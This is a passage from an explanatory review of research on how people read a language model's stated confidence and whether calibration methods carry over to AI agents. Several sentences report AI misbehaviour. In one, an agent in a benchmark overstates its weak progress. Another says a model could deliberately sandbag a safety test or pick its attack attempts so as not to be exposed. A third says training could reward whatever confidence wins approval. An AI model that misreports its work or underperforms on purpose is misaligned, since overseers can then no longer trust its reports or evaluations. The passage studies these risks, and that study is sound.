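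### How people respond to a language model's confidence

A language model's users usually see its prose but not its probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about correctness users lose as a result. People read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates.

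Other participants read explanations that opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and they adjusted their estimates accordingly. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's probability, and found that people's estimates there were better calibrated and better separated correct answers from incorrect ones. This only simulates the remedy, because no group used a model whose wording always matched its probability.

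Even in the matched cases, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. People lacked the knowledge to improve on a doubtful answer. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model answers they rejected were right 39 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues had found the same pattern with income predictions.

More detailed information about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, half of them wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the argument, a third saw uncertain words shaded red, and a control group saw no uncertainty information.

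The shading made people agree with the model more often, possibly because it shows how predictable each word was, so a fluent false statement has little red in it. Scores for each step led people to do fewer web searches and open fewer links, perhaps because they relied on the scores instead of checking for themselves. No display reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the scores that current methods produce, including overconfident ones, so better scores might have helped more.

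According to earlier work, the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, whichever type of explanation they saw.

A developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gives the same prompt to two agents and has more confidence if their results are similar. Kaddour and colleagues' results suggest that agreement between models can be misleading. Before the work began, their three models, each from a different company, agreed in 87 per cent of cases on whether a fix would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared forecasts were correct. When the models were told to look for bugs in finished patches, they agreed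 half as often, and 38 per cent of the shared forecasts were correct.

### The case for transfer and the case against

Of these methods, scoring rules apply best to learned agents and language models. They need only forecasts and results, so an evaluator can use them on any system, and Hathidara's work shows that they can also train one. However, the Brier reward is only sure to favour honest forecasts when nothing else in training depends on the forecast. If a company also rewarded its agent for winning approval to start tasks, training would favour whatever level of confidence wins approval. Ordinary training may already have a similar effect. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites work that links confident wording to training on human preferences, because people prefer answers that sound certain.

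External standards still apply to work that somebody can check, but they must be written carefully, even in mathematics. Two of the conjectures in Khaitan and colleagues' list left out a condition from the original problem. The model found correct counterexamples to the statements as written, but these did not resolve the problems mathematicians had posed, so the researchers excluded both conjectures.

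Open-ended work may not produce a result that can be scored. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent trying to improve a learning algorithm wrote that its "pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method. That statement is plainly wrong only because the benchmark had set a comparison in advance, and an agent asked to "find something interesting in these data" has no such comparison.

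Separating confidence into factors is the hardest part to transfer. FaMSeC computes each factor from different data, so a low score indicates what to repair. A language model has no separate self-model to inspect, and a single stated percentage mixes doubts about the request, the code and the search for a fix. The model can list its reasons, but that list is also generated text and may not describe what produced the number. Designers can still separate some causes from outside the model, as Hathidara does with task difficulty and the quality of an attempt, and as KnowNo does with ambiguous instructions.

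There is evidence that language models act on the confidence they state. Barkan and colleagues found that each model quite consistently accepted contracts when its stated chance of success was above some threshold and refused them when it was below. These decisions were reasonable given the models' forecasts, but poor because the forecasts were too high. More accurate forecasts should therefore improve agents' decisions, including decisions their users wouldn't want them to make. Barkan and colleagues point out that a model that knows which questions it can answer could deliberately aim for a low score on a safety test, and that an agent carrying out a cyberattack could avoid the attempts most likely to fail and expose it.

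For now, an engineer can get a more useful report by putting the record first and the model's own estimate second. With the figures for GPT-5.2-Codex, it might be:

> This model has fixed 35 of 100 bugs of similar difficulty, judged by tests hidden from it. It gives this patch a 73 per cent chance of being correct, which is the average chance it gives all its patches, correct and incorrect. Nobody has run the full tests on this patch yet.
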